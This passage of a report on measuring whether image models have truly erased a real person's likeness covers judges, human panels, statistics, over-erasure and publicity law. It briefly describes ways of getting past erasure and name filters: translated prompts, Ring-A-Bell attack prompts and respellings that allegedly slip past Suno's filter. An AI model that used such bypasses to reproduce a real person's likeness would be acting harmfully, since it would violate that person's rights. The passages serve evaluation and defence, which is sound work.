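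Aldecott's appearance has also changed over twenty years, so the tester should compare each image with several photographs of him and keep the highest score. More photographs give an image of a stranger more chances to match, so the threshold has to account for how many are used. In a test on 142 people with up to nine extra photographs each, Parlayıcı and colleagues calculated separate thresholds for different numbers of photographs.

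They also recommend measuring the change in similarity itself, which needs no threshold. A success rate can barely change when it is already close to 0% or 100%. When they varied the strength of one attack, the difference between two success rates changed by a factor of 8.2, while the underlying difference in similarity changed by a factor of only 1.34. An erasure test can report the average similarity before and after the edit alongside the share of matches, so that readers can see whether an image fell just short of the threshold or far below it.

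A threshold can't prove that an image identifies someone, however carefully the tester sets it. Mai and colleagues describe a study of six sets of synthetic faces in which software matched some of the faces to real people in the training data. Human reviewers who checked the matches found that some had no visible face, and they disagreed about whether the two faces in others were alike.

### What NAMESAKES measured, and how people compared

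*NAMESAKES* is the most thorough attempt to find out which people an image model can draw. For each of its 1,269 real names and their made-up counterparts, Alper and colleagues generated four portraits with each of two SDXL models and two FLUX models. Their main score, reference similarity, is the average similarity between a person's photograph and the generated faces:

$$s = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_i \cdot e_{\text{photo}}$$

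Here *k* is the number of portraits and each *e* is a face embedding of length 1.

They then tried to predict this score without the photograph, by checking whether the portraits resemble one another. If a model has learned Aldecott's face, it should draw roughly the same man every time. If it hasn't, it should invent a new one. Their measure of this is dispersion, the average squared distance of the embeddings from their mean, *ē*:

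$$\delta = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \lVert e_i - \bar{e}\rVert^2$$

For four portraits with an average similarity of *r* to one another, the dispersion is 0.75 × (1 − *r*). Four very similar faces with *r* = 0.8 have a dispersion of 0.15, and four dissimilar ones with *r* = 0.2 have 0.6. A second measure compares a name's average face with the average face for every other name and keeps the closest match, because unfamiliar names tend to produce the same few generic faces.

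Together, the two measures explained 58% of the variation in reference similarity for the basic SDXL model but only 35% for FLUX.1 [dev]. Dispersion alone explained 55% and 22%. FLUX draws celebrities less faithfully, and its images of any one prompt vary less, so consistent faces are weaker evidence that it has learned a real person. The researchers also used the measures to separate real names from made-up ones. Given a random name of each kind, the method ranked the real one as better known 86% of the time for SDXL and 78% for FLUX.1 [dev]. These figures rose to 95% and 89% for the more famous half of the names.

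Alper and colleagues suggest that future work could use their method to evaluate erasure. The method would suit a private person who doesn't want to hand over photographs. If an erased model still draws the same man whenever someone types "Perrin Aldecott", it still links the name to a particular face. That face might not be his, though, because some erasure methods deliberately replace the target's face with one fixed substitute. A tester who has a photograph of him should therefore compare the generated images with it.

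To check the software's judgments against people's, the researchers recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. For each of 100 celebrities, workers saw a real photograph and an SDXL portrait and rated the resemblance from 1 to 5. Each celebrity received nine usable ratings. The researchers also included a hidden pair of real photographs of the same person and discarded the work of anyone who rated that pair below 4.

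People's ratings of how alike the faces were had a correlation of 0.56 with reference similarity, the software score. The score therefore accounts for about 31% (0.56²) of the variation in the ratings. The results differed widely between groups.

| Group | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| All 100 celebrities | 0.56 |
| White | 0.74 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 0.72 |
| Black | 0.44 |
| Asian | 0.36 |
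| Men | 0.65 |
| Women | 0.47 |

Each group is only part of a sample of 100, so the exact figures are uncertain. But the pattern fits earlier findings of racial and gender bias in face recognition. A tester who relies on face similarity alone will probably misjudge an erasure more often for an Asian woman than for a white man. The correlations don't show whether those mistakes would be missed leaks or false reports of leaks.

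The workers also had an easier task than a viewer who comes across a picture online, because they saw the celebrity's name and photograph before they rated the generated face. The study therefore measures how much two faces resemble each other, and a portrait could score 3 out of 5 even if no one could name the person unprompted.

### Asking a vision-language model

A vision-language model can analyse the whole picture and answer in words, so it is the only one of the three kinds of software that could detect evocation. Its answer depends heavily on the question. Grebe and colleagues asked their judge whether the image showed a particular person, and told it to answer only yes or no, and to answer no if unsure. It recognised Albert Einstein in one of 100 images after erasure.

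The judge is given the person's name, which makes recognition easier, but is told to answer "no" when in doubt, which makes recognition harder. This worked well on the original model's clear portraits. After an erasure, however, the borderline images are the ones that matter, and the instruction favours the developer by counting doubtful images as unrecognised. It would be fairer to ask the judge "Who, if anyone, is this?" and record doubtful answers separately.

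Some models decline to name people. Singh and colleagues gave GPT-4o 800 images, and it refused to respond to 41, 40 of which contained public figures. It detected public figures in 78.2% of the images it answered about, but in only 61.5% if refusals counted as failures. An open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, never refused but scored almost the same, 60.4%, because it failed to recognise less prominent people. In an erasure test, both refusals and recognition failures would make the image model look safer than it is. The tester can at least count refusals and send those images to another judge.

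The opposite error is to name someone who isn't in the picture. *MANDELA-BENCH* (Bao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether vision-language models notice edits to well-known photographs. In 132 photographs, the researchers replaced a public figure's face with a synthetic one and left the rest unchanged. They asked 36 models who was in each picture. Six models named the original public figure for at least half of the photographs, and the highest rate was 72.7%.

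The models often accepted edited photographs as authentic even when they could tell the faces apart. When Bao and colleagues showed the faces on their own, the model Kimi-K3 distinguished the replacement from the original in 55 of 119 cases. Asked whether the full versions of those 55 edited photographs were authentic, it accepted 35 of them, and it named the missing person in 17 of its answers.

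Removing the familiar scene made Kimi-K3 more accurate. The researchers had edited another 145 photographs to insert, away from the main figure, someone who could not have been present. Cropping out the famous composition and adding a caption with the event and date raised Kimi-K3's accuracy, averaged over edited and genuine photographs, from 64.4% to 74.6%. Adding the caption without cropping lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.4%.

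A vision-language model therefore can't be trusted to judge a face when it is given the whole picture. If the erased model draws a stranger in Aldecott's suit on Aldecott's stage, the vision-language model may label the image "Perrin Aldecott", and the tester would wrongly report that the erased model had reproduced his face. To test the face, the tester has to crop it and show it alone. For the likeness criterion, the tester shows the figure with the clothes and background painted grey.

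*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of AI-generated sexual images on the forum 4chan, partly follows this approach. It gives one vision-language model the cropped face and asks for a name, then gives another model the full image and the first model's answer, so the two judgments aren't independent. An erasure test should make the two judgments in separate sessions.

Naming a person from clues other than the face is an error in a face test, but it is useful evidence of evocation, because the viewers in *White* also named a person whose face wasn't there. If the judge names Aldecott from the whole picture but not from the face alone, the judge has used something other than the face. In Bao and colleagues' photographs, that could be the setting, hair, clothes or posture, since they replaced only the face. Showing the grey version as well would help to separate these clues.

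A model's answer is still a poor substitute for a viewer's. The photographs in this benchmark are famous, and a model may have been trained on many copies of each one. It could name a politician from the arrangement of chairs at a conference that few people remember. This effect might be weaker for a newly generated picture of Aldecott's stage, which matches no famous photograph exactly. Vision-language models are best used to search thousands of images for ones that people should review. Those people should also review a random sample of the images in which the model named nobody, to check for identifications it missed.

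### A panel of people who know the person

Since the law is concerned with what people recognise, a human panel is the most direct test. Its members must know the target, but asking for fans of Perrin Aldecott would give away the answer. Instead, applicants can tick the programmes they watch on a list of thirty, and the tester can invite those who tick *The Ninth Bell*. After the last question, everyone sees a real photograph of Aldecott and tries to name him. The results should show separately the answers of those who succeed, since someone who can't name him from a photograph was unlikely to name him from a generated image.

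For the whole image, the questions come in this order, without any name:

1. "Whom, if anyone, does this picture refer to?"
2. "Who, if anyone, does it bring to mind?"
3. "What in the picture makes you think so?"

As before, only the first answer decides whether the image fails. The third shows which clue led the viewer to that answer. A different group answers the questions for the two narrower criteria and sees the grey version before the original. If the tester wants to ask "Is this Perrin Aldecott?", that question has to come last, because nobody can give an unprompted answer after reading his name.

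Singh and colleagues' study shows why viewers should answer in their own words. The researchers asked 35 students whether images contained things such as public figures, copyrighted characters or weapons, and had them describe in up to three words anything they recognised. The students still reported recognisable content after editing in 15.4% of judgments, but this fell to 10.2% once the researchers set aside vague descriptions such as "superhero". A yes-or-no question would have hidden that difference. The percentages don't carry over to celebrities, because the images covered much more than people.

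The panel also needs control images. If 3 of 50 viewers name Aldecott when they see another quiz host in a green suit, about 6% of viewers may name him in other images only because they think of him whenever they see a quiz.

Neither the viewers nor the staff who show them the images should know which model made each image or what result the developer wants. Viewers should also not see the same scene both before and after erasure, because someone who has just identified Aldecott in a clear portrait will look for him in the next picture. Singh and colleagues took the same precaution.

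Showing a viewer several Aldecott images causes the same problem on a larger scale. But if 50 viewers judge each of 100 images and each viewer sees only one, the tester needs 5,000 people. If each viewer sees four, mixed in among dozens of unrelated pictures, 1,250 are enough. The tester can then randomize the order and compare viewers' answers for their first Aldecott image with their answers for the fourth. If viewers name him much more often in the fourth, they have worked out what the test is about, and only the first answers are reliable.

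Someone has to decide which written answers count. "The man from *The Ninth Bell*" names Aldecott, but "*The Ninth Bell*" on its own names only a programme, so the tester should record such answers separately or follow up with "Anyone in particular?" Two people should sort the answers without seeing each other's decisions. Cohen's kappa then measures how far they agree beyond what chance would produce:

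$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p_o* is the share of answers on which they agree and *p_e* is the share expected by chance. Suppose they sort 200 answers and each decides that 76 name Aldecott. If they agree on 188, *p_o* is 0.94. Chance agreement is 0.38² + 0.62², or about 0.53, so kappa is about 0.87. That is high, and they can settle the other twelve answers by discussion.

If half the viewers name Aldecott in a picture and half don't, two viewers chosen at random will agree only half the time, which is the lowest possible figure for a yes-or-no result. Nobody has made a mistake, because the picture identifies him to some people who know him and not to others. The tester should publish the share of viewers who named him instead of taking a majority vote.

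### How the panel differs from a survey for court

In the publicity cases, judges had little systematic evidence of what viewers thought. Surveys are more familiar in trademark cases, including claims of false endorsement. The best-known format is named after a 1976 dispute over Eveready lamps, in which interviewers showed people a lamp and asked who they thought produced it, and why. Courts look for much the same things in a survey as scientists do, including suitable respondents, questions that don't suggest the answer, and a control group.

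The panel uses this design but asks whom the picture refers to, whereas a false-endorsement survey asks whether that person approved the advertisement or has some connection with the product. If a survey asks both questions, the identity question should come first and the two results should be kept separate.

Choosing the control picture is harder for evocation than for endorsement. In the earlier example, 37 of 50 viewers name Aldecott when they see a stranger in his suit on his stage. Suppose that 15 of 50 viewers in a second group name him when they see a woman in a grey coat on the same stage, and 2 of 50 in a third group name him when they see a host in a green suit on a different set. A survey expert would normally subtract the control result from the test result. With the green-suit picture as the control, 70% of viewers identify Aldecott because of something in the picture. The figure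 falls to 44% if the control is the picture of the woman, because the subtraction also removes viewers who recognised him from the stage.

Kozinski's argument about the set supports the second figure, while Goodwin's rule supports the first. A tester who publishes only one of them takes a side in the dispute, perhaps without noticing.

A court would probably also want different respondents. False-endorsement surveys usually sample likely buyers of the advertised product, many of whom may never have heard of *The Ninth Bell*. If 74% of informed viewers name Aldecott, but only one likely buyer in five knows the show and nobody else recognises him, then about 15% of likely buyers would name him. The figure for informed viewers is the better measure of the erasure, since it doesn't fall just because the target is obscure. Survey respondents in a lawsuit would also see the finished advertisement,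 and its wording could add clues missing from the generated image, as the caption about the longest-running game show did for Vanna White.

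## Calculating how often the person comes back and what else was lost

Suppose a tester writes 200 prompts about Perrin Aldecott that don't name him, and uses the erased model to generate five images from each, or 1,000 in total. Most of the prompts ask for a quiz host and mention at most one other cue, instead of fully describing his suit, bell and stage. The tester runs the same prompts on the control model, which never learned what Aldecott looks like. All the numbers for Aldecott in this section are invented.

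The tester has decided in advance that an image identifies him if at least half of the panel members who know *The Ninth Bell* name him. Under the evocation criterion, the panel identifies him in 30 of the erased model's images and 10 of the control model's:

$$\text{leakage rate} = \frac{30}{1000} = 3\%, \qquad \text{excess over control} = 3\% - 1\% = 2 \text{ percentage points}$$

As before, the 3% includes every picture that people take to refer to Aldecott, and an estimated 2 points of that depend on something the model kept about him.

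### Allowing for images from the same prompt

The 30 identifications come from only 15 of the 200 prompts. Two prompts produced him in all five images, one prompt in four images, one in three images, two in two images, and nine in one image. If every image had the same independent 3% chance, a prompt would almost never produce him in all five. The prompt's wording evidently affects whether he appears, so images from the same prompt are correlated.

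To measure the correlation, the tester looks at pairs of images from the same prompt. Five images make 10 pairs, so 200 prompts make 2,000, and both images identify Aldecott in 31 of them. If *p* is the share of images that identify him and *q* is the share of pairs in which both do, then

$$\rho = \frac{q - p^2}{p(1-p)} = \frac{0.0155 - 0.0009}{0.0291} \approx 0.5$$

With *m* images per prompt, *n* images carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

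$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho} = \frac{1000}{1 + 4 \times 0.5} \approx 333$$

If the images were independent, Wilson's method, which suits small proportions, would give a 95% confidence interval of 2.1% to 4.3% for the leakage rate. With an effective sample size of 333, the interval is 1.6% to 5.4%.

The correction matters more for the excess. Treating all 2,000 images as independent gives an interval of roughly 0.8 to 3.2 points, which would be good evidence that the model kept something. If the control images are correlated to the same degree, the interval is about −0.1 to 4.1 points, so the true excess could be zero.

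Because both models received the same prompts, the tester can get a better interval with a method called the bootstrap. A program draws 200 prompts at random from the 200, allowing repeats, and recalculates the excess from all ten images for each prompt drawn. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Images from the same prompt always stay together, so the program doesn't need to estimate the correlation between them.

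Adding prompts helps more than adding images per prompt. One image from each of 1,000 prompts would count as nearly 1,000 independent images, provided the prompts were not just rewordings of one another. The panel would not have to judge any more images than if the same number came from fewer prompts.

### What repeated attempts do

The earlier formula for a determined user applies here. If the person comes back in 2% of images, the chance that at least one of fifty independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The table gives the chance for other rates and numbers of attempts.

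| Chance per image | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (control model) | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 98% |
| 3% (erased model) | 26% | 78% | 99.8% |

The full leakage rate of 3% is the right one for predicting what a user will get, since the user doesn't care whether the likeness came from the model or from the prompt. In the control row, even with a model that never learned Aldecott, someone who makes fifty attempts has a 39% chance of getting a picture that brings him to mind.

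These figures assume that the user tries a new prompt each time. At a rate of 3%, the formula predicts a 14% chance of success for a user who picks one of the 200 prompts and generates five images from it. In the test, only 15 of the 200 prompts (7.5%) succeeded. Most prompts would keep failing however often the user repeated them. But anyone who finds one of the two prompts that worked every time needs only one attempt and can tell other people the wording. The tester should therefore report the result for the worst prompt as well as the average.

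### What a result of zero allows

Suppose that a stricter test produces 300 independent images and the panel identifies Aldecott in none. The leakage rate might still not be zero. If it were 1%, the chance of seeing no identifications would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. The highest rate that a result of zero allows at 95% confidence is the *p* that satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

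If a test of 300 independent images produces no identifications, the 95% upper confidence limit on the identification rate is about 1%. If the images instead came from 60 prompts, with five images per prompt and a correlation of 0.5 between images from the same prompt, they would count as only 100 independent images, and the limit would be about 3%. A tester can't estimate this correlation from a test with no identifications, so it is safer to use a new prompt for each image. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 independent images with no identifications.

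Several published results therefore look less conclusive. Grebe and colleagues' judge recognised Angela Merkel in none of 100 images after erasure, which is consistent with a true recognition rate of up to 3%, even if the images were independent. Patel and colleagues reported rates of zero for Angelina Jolie and Brad Pitt, probably from 64 images each, which is consistent with true rates of up to 4.6%. These limits also apply only to prompts like the ones tested.

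### One figure for each person and each criterion

An average over many people can hide the result for the one person who has a legal claim. Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024) provide the largest set of figures for individual celebrities in *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*. They erased ten celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.5, one at a time, with each of seven methods. For every celebrity, a language model wrote about 10,000 prompts that combined the name with details such as clothes, gestures and surroundings. The researchers added 5,000 translations into Spanish, French, German, Italian and Portuguese, and 1,000 prompts from the Ring-A-Bell attack. They used the GIPHY detector to check whether the celebrity had appeared.

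The table gives percentages of images. Its last column measures over-erasure, which the next part explains. Two of the methods were not described earlier. Safe Latent Diffusion steers the model away from the name while it generates an image, and Selective Amnesia retrains the model with a penalty for changing weights that matter to other concepts.

| Method | Celebrity found, English prompts: average | Highest of the ten | Celebrity found, translated prompts: average | Highest of the ten | Related words drawn correctly |
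|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8 | 73.6 | 68.6 | 80.2 | 48.2 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 1.2 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 37.8 |
| Concept ablation | 2.2 | 5.1 | 12.8 | 44.4 | 42.9 |
| ESD | 8.5 | 21.2 | 7.1 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| UCE | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 37.1 |
| Selective Amnesia | 0.2 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 9.9 |
| Receler | 0.8 | 5.8 | 0.8 | 4.3 | 23.0 |
| MACE | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 24.1 |

After ESD, the detector found Leonardo DiCaprio in 21.2% of images but Lady Gaga in only 3.7%. With concept ablation, rates were low for all ten people when the prompts were in English. When the prompts were translated, Taylor Swift's rate rose from 2.1% to 44.4% and Tom Cruise's from 0.5% to 37.5%, while nobody else's exceeded 9.2%. The ten-person average of 12.8% doesn't represent any of them. Each person would bring a separate claim, so Elon Musk's lower rate would not help Swift.

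Averaging over criteria would be just as misleading. Suppose that 12 of Aldecott's 30 images fail the recognisable likeness criterion, and 9 of those 12 also fail the realistic replica criterion. The control model has one likeness failure and no replica failures. The excess is then 0.9 points for replicas, 1.1 for likenesses and 2 for evocation. A developer worried mainly about digital-replica laws would look at the 0.9% replica rate, while one who expects a court to follow *White* would look at the 3% evocation rate.

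### Measuring what else the model lost

For the last column, Moon and colleagues took the 100 entries in WordNet, a dictionary database, that CLIP rated closest to each erased concept. They generated ten images of each with the prompt "a photo of" and the word, and measured the share that showed what the word named, which they call pinpoint-ness. The original model scored 48.2% for words close to the celebrities, so that figure, not 100%, is the baseline for the erased models. ESD kept 42% of the original score, UCE 77% and Selective Amnesia 21%.

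(An appendix table gives these percentages for art styles and gives celebrities higher ones, 69.8% for the original model and 69.6% for UCE. The labels there are probably the wrong way round. If they are right, UCE lost almost nothing.)

Erasing a person can also make the model worse at drawing ordinary things. After MACE erased Taylor Swift, the model drew a recognisable rapper in 2 of 10 images, down from 10, and a prince in 1, down from 10. The researchers' study of Pikachu, a yellow cartoon animal, is closer to the case of Aldecott's mustard suit. The original model drew a banana in 8 of 10 images. After ESD erased Pikachu, it drew one in 2 of 10, and after MACE erased Pikachu, the bananas were the wrong colour. Ten images per word is a small sample, but a tester of Aldecott's erasure should still ask the model for yellow clothes.

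Moon and colleagues also checked whether the rest of the scene survived when a prompt named an erased celebrity. If the prompt put Ariana Grande in front of a city skyline with a hot air balloon, a vision-language model would look for the skyline and the balloon. UCE kept 57.6% of such details, slightly more than the original model's 55.5%, and Receler kept 47.0%. A high score is good for most users, but the measure suits only scenes that identify nobody because, as with localised erasure, it would give the erased model a higher score for keeping Aldecott's bell and stage.

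Choosing test words by their closeness in CLIP finds damage that a tester might not think to look for. Testers can instead choose things with a known relationship to the target. Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, did this with EraseBench, which covers more than 100 concepts. They tested objects that look alike, artists with similar styles, members of the same category, and things people usually mention together, such as the sun and moon. They ran five erasure methods on Stable Diffusion and used CLIP to classify the results.

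For objects that look alike, the original model produced the right one in 85.0% of images. After UCE, it still did so in 82.7%, but CLIP also still recognised the erased object in 41.8%. With Receler, CLIP recognised the erased object in only 8.1% of images, but accuracy on similar objects fell to 65.4%. For things usually mentioned together, accuracy on the one that wasn't erased fell from 88.5% to 57.5% with Receler and only to 86.1% with UCE. These scores concern objects, not people, but erasing Aldecott could similarly affect images of the scorekeeper who always stands beside him, even though nobody has asked for her to be erased.

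Eleven participants also compared pairs of images of unerased concepts, one from the original model and one from an edited model. They generally preferred the quality of the original model's images and found fewer distortions in them. A classifier that only checks whether a tiger is present would not detect misplaced legs, so a test for over-erasure of people should include some human judgments of the faces.

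### Protecting people who resemble the target

The obvious remedy, giving the erasure method a list of similar people to preserve, can bring the target back. When Amara and colleagues erased "cat" and protected more and more similar animals, the images of those animals improved, but the cat gradually reappeared.

The method in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* had the same difficulty with celebrities. It identifies the features that the target shares with the protected concepts and removes mainly the target's other features. When the target was Bruce Lee and the protected list did not overlap with him, the CLIP score for his name fell from about 31 in the original model to 17.19. With a list of related concepts, it fell only to 22.88. At one setting that protected the list too strongly, images of Tom Cruise changed less than at the recommended setting, but Bruce Lee's score stayed at 30.01,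 so the method had erased almost nothing. A developer who looked only at the preservation figures might have chosen that setting.

*Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning* (Shivam, Adjeroh and colleagues, 2026) describes a more selective approach that adjusts the text encoder's signals while the model runs. For each word, the program measures how far the signal points towards the target person and subtracts at most that amount. If the signal doesn't point that way, the program leaves it unchanged. The researchers erased eight people from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and checked four similar people for each, such as Joe Biden when the target was Barack Obama.

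With the same prompts and random seeds, faces generated before and after the edit had an average similarity of 0.160 for the targets and 0.760 for the similar people. The software found no face in 20.8% of the targets' images (10 of 48, judging by the other figures), so the 0.160 describes only the rest. The comparison used the original model's images, not photographs. Where the original model drew a person inconsistently, a low similarity is weak evidence that viewers would no longer recognise them.

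Shivam and colleagues combine the two results into one score by subtracting the damage from the erasure. A tester should keep them separate, because the combined score can hide damage. In one of their comparisons, a simpler version of the method got the better combined score (0.391 against 0.381), although it preserved similar people's faces less well (0.722 against 0.848). The combined score was calculated with CLIP and reflected little of that loss.

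Localised erasure has to remove one person from a picture while preserving anyone else in it. Shi and colleagues tested this with prompts that asked for an erased celebrity and another celebrity together. With Bill Clinton as the target, the version of ESD that changes the layers outside cross-attention removed him from every image, but the detector recognised his companion in only 14.67%. UCE also removed him from every image and kept the companion in 58.67%. Their own neighbour-aware method left Clinton in 1.33% of images and kept the companion in 96.67%, which is close to ideal when measured by faces. In Aldecott's case, however, the companion would be the scorekeeper in the red gown, and her presence is one of the clues to who is standing next to her.

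### The price of blocking evocation

Under the two narrower criteria, a good method can in principle remove the target without affecting images of anyone else, because the target's face and build belong to one person. This is impossible under the evocation criterion, because the method would also have to remove suits, bells and stages that belong in images of other people.

The factorial example from earlier gives a rough idea of what else is lost as the developer prevents more identifications. Over its eight prompts, viewers identified Aldecott in 112 of the erased model's 800 images. If the developer prevents the model from drawing the suit, the bell and the stage together, and blocked images identify nobody, the number of identifications falls by 38 to 74. Few people other than Aldecott's fans and imitators would miss the combination. Blocking every pair of cues as well leaves only 21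 identifications, but then nobody can use the model to draw a man in a mustard suit on a blue stage. To remove the last 21, the developer would have to block each cue on its own, and eventually block quiz hosts altogether.

Applied to Vanna White, the same policy would stop a model from drawing blonde presenters in evening gowns, and then letter boards and quiz show sets. Kozinski made a similar complaint about White's legal victory, which he said gave her a right in her job. Much of what the model could no longer draw would be lawful, including pictures of other presenters and of the programme itself, and parodies of White that a court might protect. The prompt does not show whether a picture will be used in a satirical magazine or in an advertisement for video recorders.

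Some researchers take the opposite side in their evaluation methods without discussing it. Shivam and colleagues erased Elon Musk and used "SpaceX rocket launch" as one of their general prompts, so any change to the rocket counted as damage. That is reasonable for people who want pictures of rockets, but someone testing for evocation would first want to know whether the rocket makes viewers think of Musk.

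### A report table

A useful report puts leakage and over-erasure in the same table, so that readers can see how much an improvement in one worsens the other. The developer in this example has tried two edits, one that acts on Aldecott's name and one that acts on his name and all the cues. Every figure is a percentage of images.

| Measure | Original model | Name erased | Name and cues erased | Control model |
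|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Aldecott identified, name-free prompts** | | | | |
| Realistic replica | 5.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Recognisable likeness | 6.5 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Evocation | 9.6 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Evocation, worst prompt | 100 | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| **Other things drawn correctly on request** | | | | |
| Other quiz hosts, by name | 81 | 77 | 52 | 80 |
| The scorekeeper, by name | 64 | 58 | 22 | 63 |
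| A brass handbell | 90 | 89 | 31 | 90 |
| A yellow suit | 93 | 92 | 40 | 92 |
| Unrelated prompts | 86 | 85 | 81 | 86 |

The table should come with the number of prompts, images and viewers, the share of viewers who must recognize the person for it to count as identification, and a confidence interval for each leakage rate. If the developer erased several people from the model, each person should have a separate table, and a summary should show the worst result next to the average.

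The edit to the name and cues has the best leakage results, and it lowers the score on unrelated prompts by five points. Most of the damage is to prompts for the handbell and the yellow suit. An over-erasure test therefore has to include the target's own cues, because unrelated prompts alone would miss most of the loss.

The control column can be used to check the developer's claims. After the edit to the name and cues, the model's evocation rate is 0.4%, lower than the 1.0% for a model that was never trained on Aldecott. If that difference is real, removing him from the model can't explain it. The edited model has become worse at drawing bells and yellow suits for everybody, so its images evoke him less often than the control's.

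## What a passed or failed test shows in law

In the invented test of 200 name-free prompts, viewers identified Perrin Aldecott in 30 of the erased model's 1,000 images. As long as those pictures stay on the tester's computer, they almost certainly don't violate his right of publicity. If a watch company put one of the same pictures in an advertisement without his permission, he might have a good claim.

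Besides identity, the common-law claim requires advantage to the defendant, lack of consent and injury. California's statute requires more. In *Kyland Young v. NeoCortext, Inc* (2023), a case about a face-swapping app, Judge Wesley Hsu listed its five elements: knowing use of the plaintiff's identity, appropriation of a name or likeness to the defendant's advantage, a direct connection between the use and a commercial purpose, lack of consent, and injury.

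An erasure test mainly provides evidence about identity, but it could also help to prove knowledge. A developer who has read that its model still evokes Aldecott in 3% of images can't easily claim it didn't know. A court would still have to decide whether knowing that a model can evoke someone amounts to knowingly using that person's identity.

### When an identifying picture is lawful

California's statute doesn't require consent for uses in news, public affairs and sports coverage, or in political campaigns. Under that exception, a newspaper could probably illustrate a report on Aldecott's retirement with a generated picture of him, though it might face other legal trouble if readers mistook it for a photograph.

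Parody can be lawful even when everyone recognises the target. In 1996 a federal appeals court protected trading cards that caricatured baseball players, even though the cards were on sale and plainly identified the players. Advertisers are less likely to succeed with this defence. Goodwin rejected it in *White* because Samsung's joke about Vanna White served mainly to sell video recorders.

Films and television programmes also have wide protection. Fenwick's *A Small Character Becomes a Big Win for Creative Freedom in California* describes *Hara v. Netflix*, which a California appeals court decided on 20 March 2026. A drag performer known as Vicky Vox said a character in the animated series *Q-Force* copied her likeness. The character appeared in one short scene with four other drag queens. The court ordered the trial judge to grant Netflix's motion to strike the claim.

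California courts also recognise a defence called transformative use, which depends on whether the celebrity's likeness is one of the raw materials of a new work or "the very sum and substance" of it. In a case about a greeting card, the Ninth Circuit refused to accept the defence as a matter of law, even though the card put Paris Hilton's head on a cartoon body. The card showed her as a waitress, as an episode of her television show had. The suit, bell and stage could therefore both identify Aldecott and weaken the defence, because they show him in the job that made him famous. A picture of him as a deep-sea diver might identify him just as well and have a better chance of counting as transformative.

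### A claim over pictures without the plaintiff's face

The app in *Young*, called Reface, let users put their own faces on celebrities in pictures and video clips. Its catalogue included Kyland Young, a cast member of the reality show *Big Brother*, and users could search it by name. Free users got watermarked pictures and could subscribe to remove the watermark. Young said the watermarked pictures worked as advertisements for subscriptions and that the app's maker, NeoCortext, had never asked for his consent.

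NeoCortext argued that its pictures were transformative because Young's face no longer appeared in them. Hsu replied that only the face had changed, and that at least some of the pictures still showed the rest of Young's body in the setting where he became a celebrity. He refused to dismiss the case, and a Ninth Circuit panel upheld that decision in *Kyland Young v. NeoCortext, Inc* (2024), noting Young's allegation that the pictures showed him in the roles that made him known.

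A face detector would have counted every successful swap as a perfect erasure of Young, which makes *Young* the best recent support for testing more than the face. But the body and the setting came from real footage of him, so the case doesn't show that a stranger in a copied costume would be enough under California's statute.

Both courts decided only that Young's allegations, if true, could support a claim. Neither found that NeoCortext had broken the law, and the appeals decision is not a precedent.

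### The user, the service and the developer

The person who publishes a picture is the most obvious defendant. On 17 November 2026, the basketball player LeBron James sued PlayVision, which makes a sports-betting app called Bron, and its two founders over an AI-generated advertisement and the app's name. According to *LeBron James Sues Bron Betting App Over AI Likeness Ad* (Tupikova, 2026), he filed the suit in Manhattan federal court and alleges that they violated his publicity rights and trademarks.

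Inquisitr's *LeBron James sues Bron over 'willful, bad-faith tactic' using his AI likeness* (2026) describes a complaint alleging that an advertisement showed an AI-generated figure resembling James sitting in a locker room and scrolling through the app. The figure had his tattoos and voice and wore his number 23 jersey with "Bron" on it. Reposts helped the advertisement reach about a million views before it came down. These are allegations, and no ruling has been reported.

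If the complaint's allegations are true, an erasure test of the model behind the advertisement would hardly matter to this case. The jury could look at the advertisement itself, and PlayVision could not defend itself by showing that the same model usually fails to draw James. The complaint still supports testing the whole image, because only some of the clues it lists are part of James's body.

A service that generates pictures for its users is in a different position, because the users choose what to ask for. In *Young*, Hsu distinguished the users, who exercised their own freedom of speech when they made pictures, from NeoCortext, which faced a claim for including Young in the app and inviting people to use him. Both courts thought a catalogue searchable by name made it plausible that the company knew it was using him.

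An ordinary image generator has no such catalogue. NeoCortext argued that Young had not specifically alleged that Reface had one, rather than just searching the web for whatever users typed. Hsu said this difference might ultimately affect NeoCortext's liability, but that he didn't have to resolve it yet. If it matters, a service that only responds to prompts should be safer than Reface was, and safer still if it has erased Aldecott and never mentions him in its marketing.

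A lawsuit about music may test how far that reasoning extends. On 31 August 2026, the singer Jason Isbell and three other musicians sued Suno, whose AI system generates songs, in federal court in Massachusetts. ArtistDirect's *Jason Isbell Leads Class-Action Lawsuit Against AI Music Generator Suno* (2026) reports that they allege Suno encoded the musicians' identities in its model, so that users could produce variants of their music by typing a name, and that Suno uses artists' names in its marketing. Stereogum's *Jason Isbell, David Lowery, & More Sue Suno* (2026) notes that the claims rest on the right of publicity and don't depend on copyright infringement.

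On 3 November, Suno asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protects using a musician's name to describe a sound (Klein, 2026, *Suno Asks Judge to Dismiss Isbell Likeness Suit, Citing First Amendment*). Suno also says that its system never passes the name to the model but translates it into tags, so that "Duran Duran" becomes "New wave, Synth-pop, Pop rock". The musicians reply that this filter is faulty and that simple changes of spelling get past it. Klein reported no ruling.

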